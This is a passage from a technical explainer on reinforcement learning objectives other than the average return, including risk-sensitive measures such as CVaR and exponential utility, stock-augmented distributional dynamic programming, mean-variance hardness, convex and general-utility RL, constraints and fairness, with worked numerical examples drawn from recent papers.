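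Hyperbolic discounting also causes convergence problems. The ratio between successive weights is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and it approaches 1, so the errors don't shrink by a fixed factor below 1. In a run that never ends, a reward of 1 per step has a total value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The objective therefore needs a time limit or rewards that eventually stop.

One way around this is to combine several ordinary value functions, because 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, an agent can learn one value function for each of several discount factors, each with its own contraction, and average them. With the factors 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the weight for a one-day delay is exactly 0.5. The weights for 10 and 11 days are 0.076 and 0.067, compared with the true 0.091 and 0.083, and they still produce the reversal. After 100 days the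 approximate weight is almost zero, while the true one is about 0.01. Covering such long delays requires factors closer to 1, which make learning slower.

A designer who wants only the hyperbolic shape can use a non-linear update instead. If each day's delay turns a value v into v/(1 + 0.1v), a reward of 10 is worth 5 after one day, 3.33 after two and 10/(1 + t) after t. The update preserves order, so preferences never reverse. It also discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones, so a reward of 15 is worth only 6 after one day. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) shows that many non-linear updates still converge. This one barely shrinks the gap between two values near zero, so convergence there can be slow.

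## Can an agent be trained to hit a target or avoid bad outcomes?

Both goals depend on the total reward in a run, so the agent usually has to know how much it has already received. Suppose the first step of a task gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that gives −2 or 12 with equal probability, and the designer wants a total of at least 10. The gamble also averages 5, so every policy has an expected total of 10 and is equally good under the standard objective.

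The gamble reaches the target half the time, whether the first reward was 0 or 10. The certain 5 always misses the target after a 0 and always reaches it after a 10. An agent that can't see the first reward therefore succeeds half the time, whether it always takes the 5, always gambles or picks at random. An agent that sees the first reward can gamble after a 0 and take the 5 after a 10, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

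### Utilities and the worst runs

The chance of reaching a target is an expected utility, an inner objective of the form E[f(G)]. For a target of 10, f(G) is 1 if the total G is at least 10 and 0 otherwise.

Another member of this family is the exponential utility:

U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)].

The logarithm and the factor 1/λ convert the result back into units of reward. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and as λ approaches 0 the score approaches the ordinary mean. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ + λσ²/2, so λ determines how much variance raises or lowers the score.

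Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of runs. The highest return in that fraction is the value-at-risk. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that banking regulation treats CVaR as a gold standard for measuring risk.

| Policy | Mean | Chance of at least 10 | Exponential utility, λ = −0.1 | CVaR, worst quarter |
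|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 5 | 10 | 0.50 | **8.80** | **5** |
| Always gamble | 10 | 0.50 | 6.53 | −2 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | 10 | **0.75** | 7.09 | −2 |

The policy most likely to hit the target does as badly in the worst quarter of its runs as a policy that always gambles, because a narrow miss and a large one count the same. A designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes therefore can't rely on maximizing the chance of success to make the agent cautious.

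### Why exponential utility needs no memory

Suppose the agent has already earned c and will earn a further x. Its exponential score depends on exp(λ(c + x)) = exp(λc) · exp(λx). The factor exp(λc) is positive and the same for every option, so past rewards never change which option is best. With λ = −0.1, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 2.73, so the agent prefers the 5 whether its first reward was 0 or 10.

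Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the mean and the exponential utilities are essentially the only continuous scores with this advantage. Their theorem covers undiscounted tasks of fixed length in which the agent knows its state and the time but not its running total of reward. The proof uses the independence axiom, which leaves only expected utilities. It also uses the requirement that a preference between two return distributions stay the same when the same amount is added to every return, which leaves only the linear and exponential utilities.

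An agent still needs the running total if it uses distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole probability distribution of future returns instead of their average. As with the maximum, the agent can't work out what it has already earned from a description of future rewards. Marthe and colleagues show that, without the running total, the only continuous scores that distributional methods can optimise exactly are those that ordinary dynamic programming can already optimise.

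Predicting the results of a fixed policy is easier than choosing the best policy. An agent can compute the variance of its future return from the mean and the mean square, both of which have simple recursive equations. CVaR has no such equations, so the agent has to approximate the distribution of returns, for example by a list of N equally likely returns. Marthe and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in CVaR that is proportional to the square of the number of steps and inversely proportional to N. They also observed quadratic growth in the error on a chain of 70 steps with N = 1,000.

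For the exponential utility, Q-learning needs only a new averaging step:

Q(s, a) ← (1/λ) log[(1 − η) exp(λQ(s, a)) + η exp(λ(r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)))].

With discounting, the agent becomes less cautious as the run goes on, so it needs to know how many steps have passed. After t steps, a future return G counts only as γᵗG, so the agent should evaluate G with λγᵗ instead of λ. At γ = 0.9, a λ of −0.1 weakens to about −0.035 after ten steps.

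Since exponential utilities are so convenient, a designer might use them to approximate other goals. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, do this with a bound on the chance of a bad result. For any negative λ,

P(G ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(λ(G − T))],

because the exponential is at least 1 whenever G is at most T and is positive otherwise. They find the best policy for every λ and choose the one with the lowest bound. This is less work than it sounds, since the best policy changes at only finitely many values of λ. In a randomly generated environment, each change almost always affects a single action in one state at one time step. A similar bound gives an approximation for CVaR.

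In the opening example, no policy from this family succeeds more than half the time, because the same action is best after a 0 and after a 10, whatever λ is. Marthe and colleagues recommend the approximation for tasks with many different reward values, where the bound is tighter and tracking the exact total takes the most computation.

### The stock

To do better, the agent has to track its total. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced a convenient way to do this with discounting. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the stock and extend it to many other goals. The stock c starts at a value the designer chooses, and after each reward it becomes

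cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ)/γ.

A negative stock is the amount of reward the agent must still earn. If the stock is −10 and the agent receives 1, it has 9 left to earn. With γ = 0.9, reward at the next step counts for only nine tenths as much as reward now, so the agent would need 10 at the next step to make up the 9. The new stock is therefore (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10.

Repeating the update gives

cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G)/γᵗ.

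The current stock plus the future return therefore equals the starting stock plus the whole return, with that sum multiplied by a scale factor. This lets the agent control the whole return using only the present state and stock. To aim for a return of at least 10, the designer sets the starting stock c₀ to −10 and asks for the starting stock plus the whole return to be at least 0.

### Distributional value iteration

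Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the stock with distributional learning. Their algorithm stores a distribution of future returns for every pair of state and stock. In each round, it computes the distribution each action would lead to, adds the current stock, scores the result with the designer's objective and stores the distribution for the best action.

In the opening example there is no discounting, and the stock before the second step is −10 or 0:

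| Stock | Result of the certain 5 | Result of the gamble | Distribution to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5, never succeeds | −12 or 2, succeeds half the time | −2 or 12 |
| 0 | 5, always succeeds | −2 or 12, succeeds half the time | 5 |

One step earlier, the algorithm adds the first reward and mixes the two stored distributions. The total is −2 or 12 with probability 0.25 each and 15 with probability 0.5, which gives the correct success rate of 0.75.

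In a task of fixed length, the method finds an optimal policy after one round per step, provided that the objective meets two conditions. Working backwards in this way is reliable exactly when both conditions hold.

The first is indifference to mixtures. If policy A is at least as good as policy B from every starting point, it must also be at least as good when the starting point is random. Every expected utility has this property, but CVaR does not. For example, if CVaR averages the worst half of runs, a certain 0 scores 0 and a coin flip between −1 and 2 scores −1. If each is replaced half the time by a certain 2, the first still scores 0, but the second now scores higher, at 0.5.

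The second condition, indifference to the discount, requires that if one distribution of returns is at least as good as another, it remains so when all the returns are multiplied by the discount factor γ. This always holds when γ = 1, so the method can optimise any expected utility in an undiscounted task of fixed length.

For endless tasks with γ below 1, the proof also uses Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in the distribution can change the score by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change. Ávila Pires and colleagues measure that size by the average gap between matching quantiles. The error then shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, as in ordinary value iteration.

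All the goals in this table are expected utilities, with x = c₀ + G:

| Goal | f(x) | Indifferent to the discount | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average return | x | Yes | Yes |
| Land close to a target | Minus the distance from x to 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep any shortfall small | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the squared distance small | −x² | Yes | No |
| Exceed a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
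| Exceed a target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | No | No |

A designer can turn the goal in the last row into the goal in the row above by subtracting the margin from the starting stock, so the last row is less of a problem than it looks.

### A target that the agent keeps postponing

Training an agent to exceed a target can fail in an endless discounted task, even if the algorithm starts from the correct answer. In a counterexample from Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent needs a discounted return above 0. It can either wait and receive a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and finish.

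Taking the reward now succeeds. Waiting one step and then taking it also succeeds, because γ is still above 0. The two options therefore tie, and the algorithm may choose to wait. But the same tie recurs at every later step, so the agent may wait forever and earn nothing. An agent that maximized its average return would not have this problem, because each delay would slightly reduce that return.

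It is unknown whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary or a weaker condition would do. It is also unknown whether a best distribution of returns always exists in the discounted case when all three conditions hold. A designer can avoid both questions by giving the task a fixed length.

### When an ordinary reward is enough

Once the state includes the stock, a designer can often use ordinary reinforcement learning. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an expected utility has an equivalent additive reward if it scales the right way under discounting. Without discounting, the reward is f(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ), the change in the score at each step, which Nägele and colleagues also use. In the opening example, the agent gets a reward of 1 when its total reaches 10 and −1 if the total then drops below 10. This is consistent with the proof that risk-averse goals can't be written as Markov rewards, because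 that proof doesn't add the stock to the state.

Distributional methods can go slightly further. Suppose a designer considers any chance of a negative total unacceptable, and all policies with such a chance equally bad. No expected utility expresses this rule, but distributional value iteration can handle it in an undiscounted task of fixed length because the rule is indifferent to mixtures. Such cases are rare, though, because any score that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility.

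The more practical advantage of a distribution of returns is that we can use it to score the same policy under any f, whereas an average is enough for only one.

### CVaR as a search over starting stocks

Although CVaR fails the mixture condition, a designer can still optimise it by solving a series of problems that meet all three. The method uses a formula that holds for any distribution of returns:

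CVaR = max over z of {z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α}.

For each level z, the designer sets c₀ = −z and trains the agent to minimize its average shortfall below z. The designer then picks the level with the highest score. For the worst quarter of runs in the opening example, three levels give:

| Level z | Smallest average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 − 0/0.25 = 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 − 0/0.25 = **5** |
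| 8 | 1.5 | 8 − 1.5/0.25 = 2 |

The best score is 5, which matches the CVaR of always taking the 5.

A single agent that takes the stock as an input can learn the shortfall problem for all levels, so the designer doesn't need to train a new agent for each. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that trying levels on a fine grid gives a policy close to the best. The designer still has to choose a wide enough range of levels, which depends on the task.

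The method can also be reversed to maximize the average of the best runs. This suits searches where one excellent result makes up for many failures. Some language models are trained with a similar aim.

### Training one agent for many targets

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep learning agent on these principles by adding the stock to an existing network that predicts quantiles of the return. They first tested it in small grids of 16 squares. In one grid, with γ = 0.997, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. When asked for a discounted return of 7, it averaged 6.95 over 30 training runs. It averaged 3.00 when asked for 3, and −3.96 when asked for −4. The same trained agent produced all of these returns, with only its starting stock changed. In another grid, with γ = 0.5, it learned to hit small targets by waiting until the discount had reduced a reward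 to the right size.

The next grid offered a safe reward of 1 or a reward of 3 surrounded by squares that gave −2 half the time. The agent chose the safe reward when the researchers asked for a high CVaR over the worst small fraction of runs. As they increased the fraction, it took the risky route more often. In some runs it took neither option and got no reward. Small errors in its predictions had made all actions look equally good, so it moved at random. Each step without a reward also divided its negative stock by γ, which made the stock more negative until no future reward could offset it.

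An agent rewarded only for its best runs chose a path with a one-in-eight chance of the highest return. The path had the same chance of returning nothing, but the agent ended with nothing in only about 3% of runs. Once an early failure had put the highest return out of reach, no action could help it reach that goal, and it often wandered onto squares with safe rewards.

In a harder test with two totals, time and points, the agent had to finish quickly while collecting a minimum number of points. When the minimum was 3, it collected 3.62 points on average and took 10.8 steps, although 10 would have been enough. When it only had to avoid losing more than about 6 points, it rarely took the shortest route. The researchers suspected that a heavy penalty for missing the minimum was magnifying small prediction errors. They raised the penalty tenfold, and the agent became even more cautious, as they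 expected.

Finally, they trained the agent to reach a particular score in the video game Pong instead of the highest one. Each game lasted 25 seconds, and they repeated the training 12 times.

| Requested discounted score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average achieved | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The agent came close to every target except 4. During training, the researchers replaced the recorded stocks with random ones, a technique they call stock editing, and they could not reproduce the results without it. The technique works because the stock does not affect how the ball and paddles move, so each recorded step is also a valid example of what would have happened with a different stock. Sharing experience across the states of a reward machine uses the same idea. The researchers suspect that the agent missed the target of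 4 because too little of its data showed how to score that highly.

The short games also suggest a limitation of discounted targets. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds adds only 0.32 to the discounted score, and a point scored after a minute adds 0.07. The agent therefore soon loses the ability to get back on target, even if the designer cares equally about every point.

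### Several totals at once

A designer may want to balance several totals, such as the service that different neighbourhoods receive. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. It can complete three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B. As in the earlier example of speed and safety, no weighted sum of the two totals is highest for the balanced option. The square root of their product, which economists call Nash welfare, is 1 for the balanced option and 0 for the others.

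As with a target, the best action depends on the totals so far. Suppose one option will add (1, 1) to the totals and the other will add (10, 0). From totals of (0, 0), the first option gives the higher product, 1 rather than 0. But if the totals are already (0, 10), the options lead to (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second gives the higher product, 100 rather than 11.

Peng and colleagues therefore give the value function three inputs, the state s, the vector of accumulated rewards R and the number of steps left t. If the whole task has T steps and W is the designer's function of the totals, then

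V(s, R, 0) = W(R),

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ E[V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1)].

Nothing is added outside the expectation, because the accumulated rewards carry everything forward and W applies only at the end.

The difficulty is the number of possible values of R. Their algorithm rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of a chosen step size δ. With d objectives, S states and A actions, the running time is proportional to

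S² · A · (T/δ)ᵈ.

For 100 steps and δ = 1, the last factor is 10,000 with two objectives and 10 billion with five. A coarser grid is faster, but the error can be large because the total is rounded at every step. If an agent earns 0.4 per step and δ is 1, the recorded total stays at 0. Guaranteeing a result within a given error of the best requires a smaller δ as the number of steps and objectives grows. The guarantee also requires W to have no jumps, so it doesn't cover the chance of reaching a target.

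The researchers tested the algorithm with δ = 1 in a taxi grid and in a game where an agent gathers resources while avoiding enemies. Each result is an average over ten random starts:

| Task and score | New algorithm | Best of four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 groups, Nash welfare | **7.56** | 6.41 |
| Taxi, 5 groups, Nash welfare | **2.31** | 1.18 |
| Taxi, 2 groups, service to the worst-off group | 3.00 | **4.07** |
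| Taxi, 5 groups, service to the worst-off group | **1.70** | 0.00 |
| Gathering, resources minus a penalty for heavy damage | **3.40** | 1.44 |

The advantage was clearest with many groups, where simple methods often left one group with no service. But with two groups, a baseline that alternated between policies served the worst-off group better. An exactly optimal policy could not do worse than a baseline on the same problem, so the guarantee evidently did not hold in these settings. The algorithm was also given the rules of the environment in advance, while most of the baselines had to learn them. It ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one, which makes moderately large grids practical but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

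### Why a variance penalty is hard

A common way to discourage risk is to maximize the mean return minus λ times its variance, where λ is now positive. The variance is E[G²] − (E[G])². The first term is an expected utility, but the second squares an average across runs, so the objective mixes an inner and an outer form. A value function that handles one run at a time can't compute this objective.

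A search like the one for CVaR gets round this. The variance is the smallest possible value of E[(G − b)²] over all numbers b, so

E[G] − λ Var(G) = max over b of E[G − λ(G − b)²].

For each b, the right-hand side is an expected utility that an agent with a stock can optimise. The earlier agent receives 0 or 1 and then chooses whether to receive 1 more. With λ = 3 and b = 1, final totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1, so the agent takes the extra 1 after a 0 and declines it after a 1, which is the best policy.

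The problem is still hard in general. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that optimizing the mean and variance of the total reward together is NP-hard in tasks of fixed length, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One difficulty is that the stock can take too many values. If the reward at each of 30 steps is either zero or a different power of two, more than a billion totals are possible. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that the field lacked an efficient approach before its own. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a task with few possible totals may be manageable.

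### A shortcut for CVaR that gives wrong answers

The running total can be any number, which makes it awkward to store in a table. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead, and many later algorithms used the same approach. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that these algorithms can return the wrong policy no matter how finely they divide the risk levels.

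The shortcut uses an imaginary adversary who decides how much of the worst fraction of runs comes from each next state. This is correct for a fixed policy, because the adversary picks out the worst runs, but it introduces an error when the agent also chooses its actions.

In the counterexample from Hau and colleagues, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the designer cares about the worst half of runs. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. If it chooses the certain 0, the worst half consists of the runs that start in state 1, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that give −50 and another 30% that give 10, so CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The agent should therefore choose the certain 0, so the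 correct value is 0.

The algorithm instead computes a value of 4. In its calculation, an adversary assigns a share ζ of the worst half to state 1. The certain 0 is then worth 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble is worth 90ζ − 50 for ζ of at least 0.4. Setting ζ = 1 would be worst for an agent that takes the 0, but the algorithm lets the agent switch to the gamble, which is worth 40 when ζ = 1. The adversary's best choice is therefore ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. A real agent can't switch in response to the adversary. It has to settle on one action in state 1, and the worst half of its runs depends on that action.

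Godbout and Durand trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. Evaluating such a policy at different levels can require incompatible assumptions about which runs are the bad ones, so the computed value can be higher than the true CVaR but never lower. They also construct an environment where no single deterministic policy of this kind is best for all starting risk levels, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level. Ávila Pires and colleagues' single agent avoids this problem because it tracks a stock instead of a risk level. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect methods that track accumulated reward.

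They also show that a risk-level method does work for value-at-risk. The agent's actions and the imagined division of risk are both chosen to maximize the result, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. For CVaR, the actions are chosen to maximize the result but the division of risk is chosen to minimize it, so the order can change the answer. Researchers had already used the mistaken CVaR version to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

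A different shortcut applies CVaR at every step, using V(s) = maxₐ CVaR[r + V(s′)]. This equation is easy to solve, but V is not the same measure as the CVaR of the total reward. Suppose a run is two independent coin flips, each worth 0 or 10. The worst half of runs averages 5, but the step-by-step rule takes the worst half of each flip and gives 0. Marthe and colleagues warn that such nested measures are usually poor approximations of the CVaR of the total and are harder to interpret.

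### Policy gradients that ignore most runs

Policy gradient methods can optimise CVaR directly, because they need only a score for each complete run. The gradient is

∇CVaR = (1/α) · E[min(G − q, 0) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where q is the current value-at-risk. Every run with a return above q has a weight of zero. If the designer cares about the worst 5%, about 95 of every 100 runs don't affect the update, and collecting 100 useful runs takes about 2,000.

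A more serious problem arises early in training. Suppose the agent fails with a return of 0 in 90% of runs and succeeds with a return of 10 in the rest. The value-at-risk for the worst 5% is 0, so the failures have a weight of 0 − 0 = 0. The successes, which are above it, also have a weight of 0. The agent therefore learns nothing, even though some of its runs succeeded.

One fix is to start with α = 1, which gives the ordinary policy gradient, and lower it as the agent improves. In this example, any α above 0.9 makes q equal to 10. The failures then have a weight of −10, and the agent learns to avoid them. If α falls too quickly, the signal disappears again.

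Another repair replaces q with a fixed level z that the agent should eventually reach, which amounts to maximizing the average of min(G, z). With z = 8, each failure has a weight of −8, so the agent has a reason to improve from the start. This is the shortfall objective from the search over starting stocks. If z equals the value-at-risk of the policy with the best CVaR, maximizing the average capped return also gives the best CVaR. The designer doesn't know that level in advance and has to adjust z during training. If z is too high, the agent behaves more like one that maximizes its average return.

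With a simulator, the designer can also create difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur. Suppose 5% of journeys have icy roads and nearly all the worst results come from them. The designer can simulate ice in half of the journeys, then weight each icy run by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each of the others by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. These weights leave the average gradient unchanged, but about ten times as many runs now include the worst results. This works only if the designer knows which conditions cause trouble and can control them. It helps much less with failures caused by the agent's own rare choices.

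## Can an agent be trained on a function of its average behaviour?

Some goals can't be scored one run at a time. The delivery firm with an emissions quota accepts a run over the quota if other runs make up for it. Its goal is an outer objective, which depends only on the occupancy measure, or how often the policy makes each transition on average. Let d(s) be the share of (discounted) time that the agent spends in state s, averaged across runs, and let J be an average return. Common goals of this kind include:

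| Goal | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|
| Explore evenly | The entropy −Σ d(s) log d(s) |
| Imitate an expert | Minus the distance between the agent's shares of time and the expert's |
| Respect a limit | Average reward, with average cost at most C |
| Treat people fairly | The lowest average, min(J₁, …, Jₖ) |

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with general utilities, or convex reinforcement learning if the designer maximizes a concave function of the occupancy measure or minimizes a convex one. A function of several average returns can express anything a function of the occupancy measure can, because a designer can define a separate reward for each transition.

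### A temporary reward

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms at the start of each run and stays there, and the designer wants the split of time between the rooms, averaged over runs, to have high entropy. If the agent picks room 1 in 90% of runs, adding a little time in a room whose share is p changes the entropy at a rate of −log p − 1. The −1 is the same for both rooms, so we can ignore it. A visit to room 1 is worth −log 0.9 = 0.11, and a visit to room 2 is worth −log 0.1 = 2.30. If the agent switches to picking room 2 in 90% of runs, the two values swap.

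A room therefore has no fixed value, so an agent can't learn one with Q-learning or temporal difference learning. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) instead uses methods that adjust the policy directly.

These methods rely on the fact that a smooth function is almost linear over short distances. If f is the designer's function and m is the current occupancy measure, a small change Δ gives

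f(m + Δ) ≈ f(m) + Σ r(s, a) Δ(s, a), where r(s, a) = ∂f/∂m(s, a).

The sum has the same form as an ordinary expected return with reward r. The agent can therefore estimate its occupancy measure, compute r, improve its policy on r for a while and then compute a new r.

The agent must not train on r for too long. In the example, the best policy for this temporary reward always picks room 2, so the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0. One solution is to mix the old policy with the new one. If the agent follows the new policy in a quarter of runs, the share of room 1 falls from 90% to 67.5%. Repeating this gives 50.6%, but a third step of the same size would overshoot to 38%, so the steps have to shrink. This is the Frank-Wolfe method, which Elad Hazan and colleagues used in 2019 for the first provably efficient algorithm of this kind.

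### Policy gradients for general utilities

A policy gradient method takes small steps anyway, so it can use the temporary reward directly. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) derives the formula from the chain rule:

∇f = Σ μ(s) Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s).

Here μ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the ordinary value of action a under the temporary reward. The only new step is to estimate the occupancy measure, which the agent can do from the runs it has already sampled.

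Researchers disagree about how hard that step is. The 2023 paper argues that it should be no harder than estimating Q, since both are averages, but it reports no experiments. Zhang and colleagues warn that estimates of a distribution over many states converge very slowly. The 2023 paper's update for learning visit counts is also wrong as printed, because it calculates a state's count from the state that follows it instead of the states that lead to it. If an agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there, the discounted counts at γ = 0.9 are 1 and 9, but the printed update gives 1 and 0.

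Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the whole occupancy measure. They use the fact that a concave f equals

f(m) = min over z of {Σ z(s, a) m(s, a) − f\*(z)},

where z is any reward function and f\* is a correction that depends only on f. The sum is the ordinary return under z, which the agent can estimate from sampled runs. An imaginary adversary searches for the z that makes the expression smallest, and for a smooth f this z is the temporary reward. The typical error in the resulting gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n sampled runs.

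Gradient ascent could still get stuck at a local maximum below the best score, because f is concave in the occupancy measure but not usually in the policy. For example, an agent that must choose the left door twice, each time with probability p, reaches the end with probability p², which is not concave in p. Zhang and colleagues prove that every local maximum is also a global one if policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one and the correspondence is smooth enough. A table of action probabilities meets these conditions if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. With exact gradients, the gap to the best score after t updates is then at most proportional to 1/t. The gap shrinks exponentially if f is strongly concave, meaning that f curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

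The constant in the 1/t bound can be very large. It includes the square of the largest ratio between the share of time the best policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where one run in a thousand starts, this factor is at least 10,000. The experiments used only Frozen Lake, a small grid, where the trained agent covered the squares much more evenly than a randomly moving one.

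### Larger problems

To handle many states, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) estimates the current occupancy measure by regression on stored experience, so it doesn't need a separate count for every state.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find a policy for each new goal without training a new agent. Neural networks learn a large family of policies from recorded data without rewards, and predict which states each policy will visit. A short list of numbers, z, identifies each policy. When the designer supplies a goal, a program tries different values of z, estimates the occupancy measure for each and keeps the policy with the best score.

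Earlier methods of this type learned an optimal policy for every ordinary reward, but these policies could all be deterministic, which isn't enough for goals such as exploring evenly. Bagatella and colleagues therefore add a bonus for random actions. The policy at z = 0 is completely random, and policies become more deterministic as z moves away from 0.

They prove that, for any differentiable f, the family contains a policy as close as desired to the best one, given perfect training and large enough networks. The search may not find this policy, since finding the best z is intractable in general. In their experiments, including some on high-dimensional tasks, the method kept the advantages of the earlier ones and worked on goals that ordinary rewards can't express.

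### Constraints

The usual way to enforce a limit on average cost is to charge the agent for the cost. With a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, the agent maximizes

J_reward − λ(J_cost − C).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary additive objective in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost. During training, the designer raises the price when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero:

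λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_cost − C)).

The delivery firm's plans A, B and C earn 1, 10 and 0, with emissions of 0, 1 and −1 relative to the quota. At an emissions price of λ, they are worth 1, 10 − λ and λ, so B is best when λ is below 5 and C is best when it is above 5. The firm's best policy uses B and C half the time each and earns 5, but an agent that always takes the best plan at the current price will keep switching between the two. Its average over training can approach the right mixture even though its latest policy is always either B, which breaks the quota, or C, which earns nothing.

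An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. If the firm uses B with probability p and C otherwise, its average emissions exceed the quota by 2p − 1. At λ = 5, the objective becomes

10p − 5(2p − 1) − (ρ/2)(2p − 1)² = 5 − (ρ/2)(2p − 1)²,

where ρ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. The even mixture is now the only best policy. Because the penalty squares an average, the agent needs the temporary reward again. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) develops this approach so that the latest policy converges, and not only the average over training.

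Another option is a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the average cost approaches the limit. Zhang and colleagues tried one on Frozen Lake with added obstacles. Without the barrier, the agent earned the most reward but hit obstacles most often. With the strongest barrier, it had the lowest cost and the lowest reward.

None of these methods controls single runs. If the firm picks B or C at random for each run, half of its runs exceed the quota.

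### Fairness between people

Suppose an agent serves two people, and the designer wants to help whoever is worse off. One policy flips a coin and gives 10 to the winner, while the other gives 4 to each person.

| Policy | Average for each person | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 to one person at random | 5 and 5 | **5** | 0 |
| Give 4 to each | 4 and 4 | 4 | **4** |

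The coin flip is fair in advance, but one person always ends up with nothing. The outer objective, the minimum of the averages, does not reflect this. Peng and colleagues used the inner objective for their taxi, which scores the totals within each run.

To train on the outer objective, we can write the minimum as a choice of weights:

min(J₁, J₂) = min over w between 0 and 1 of {wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂}.

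For any fixed w, the agent has an ordinary reward. The adversary puts more weight on whoever is worse off, and the agent adjusts its policy in response. Zahavy and colleagues describe convex reinforcement learning in general as a game like this, where one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. The minimum of the two averages has a kink where they are equal, and the best policy often lies there. The gradient formulas assume a smooth function, so they don't apply at the kink, and the agent can jump back and forth as it did with the Lagrange multiplier.

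The right choice also depends on how many runs the two people share. Suppose the designer adds up what each person receives over several runs and scores a policy by the worse-off person's average per run. The coin flip's expected score is 0 after one run, 3.1 after four and 4.02 after 16, so it needs 16 runs to overtake the policy that gives 4 to each. An agent that remembered the previous run could instead alternate which person it favours, which would give each an average of 5 after only two runs.

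### When a good average hides bad runs

The same problem affects exploration. A policy that picks one of two rooms at random and stays there spends half its time in each on average. Its average behaviour has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible, but each run has an entropy of 0. If a door connects the rooms, an agent that alternates between them has an entropy of 0.69 both in its average behaviour and in each run.

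*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that most work on convex reinforcement learning optimizes average behaviour, which is equivalent to assuming infinitely many runs. For a concave f, the score of the average behaviour is never lower than the average score, so this assumption can make a policy look better than it is, but never worse.

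*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows how the gap depends on the number of runs, K. Suppose the designer wants to minimize the sum of the squared shares of time spent in two rooms, which is 1 for an agent that stays in one room and 0.5 for an even split. If the agent picks a room at random for each run and stays there, the expected cost of its combined behaviour over K runs is 0.5 + 1/(2K). This is 1 for one run and 0.55 for ten, compared with 0.5 for its average behaviour. The paper also gives a general lower bound on the gap for costs that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to 1/K and to the variance of the shares between runs, and it is exact in this example.

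They also prove an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score over K runs of H steps differs from the score of the average behaviour by at most

L(√(2SA log(2H/δ)/K) + 2γᴴ),

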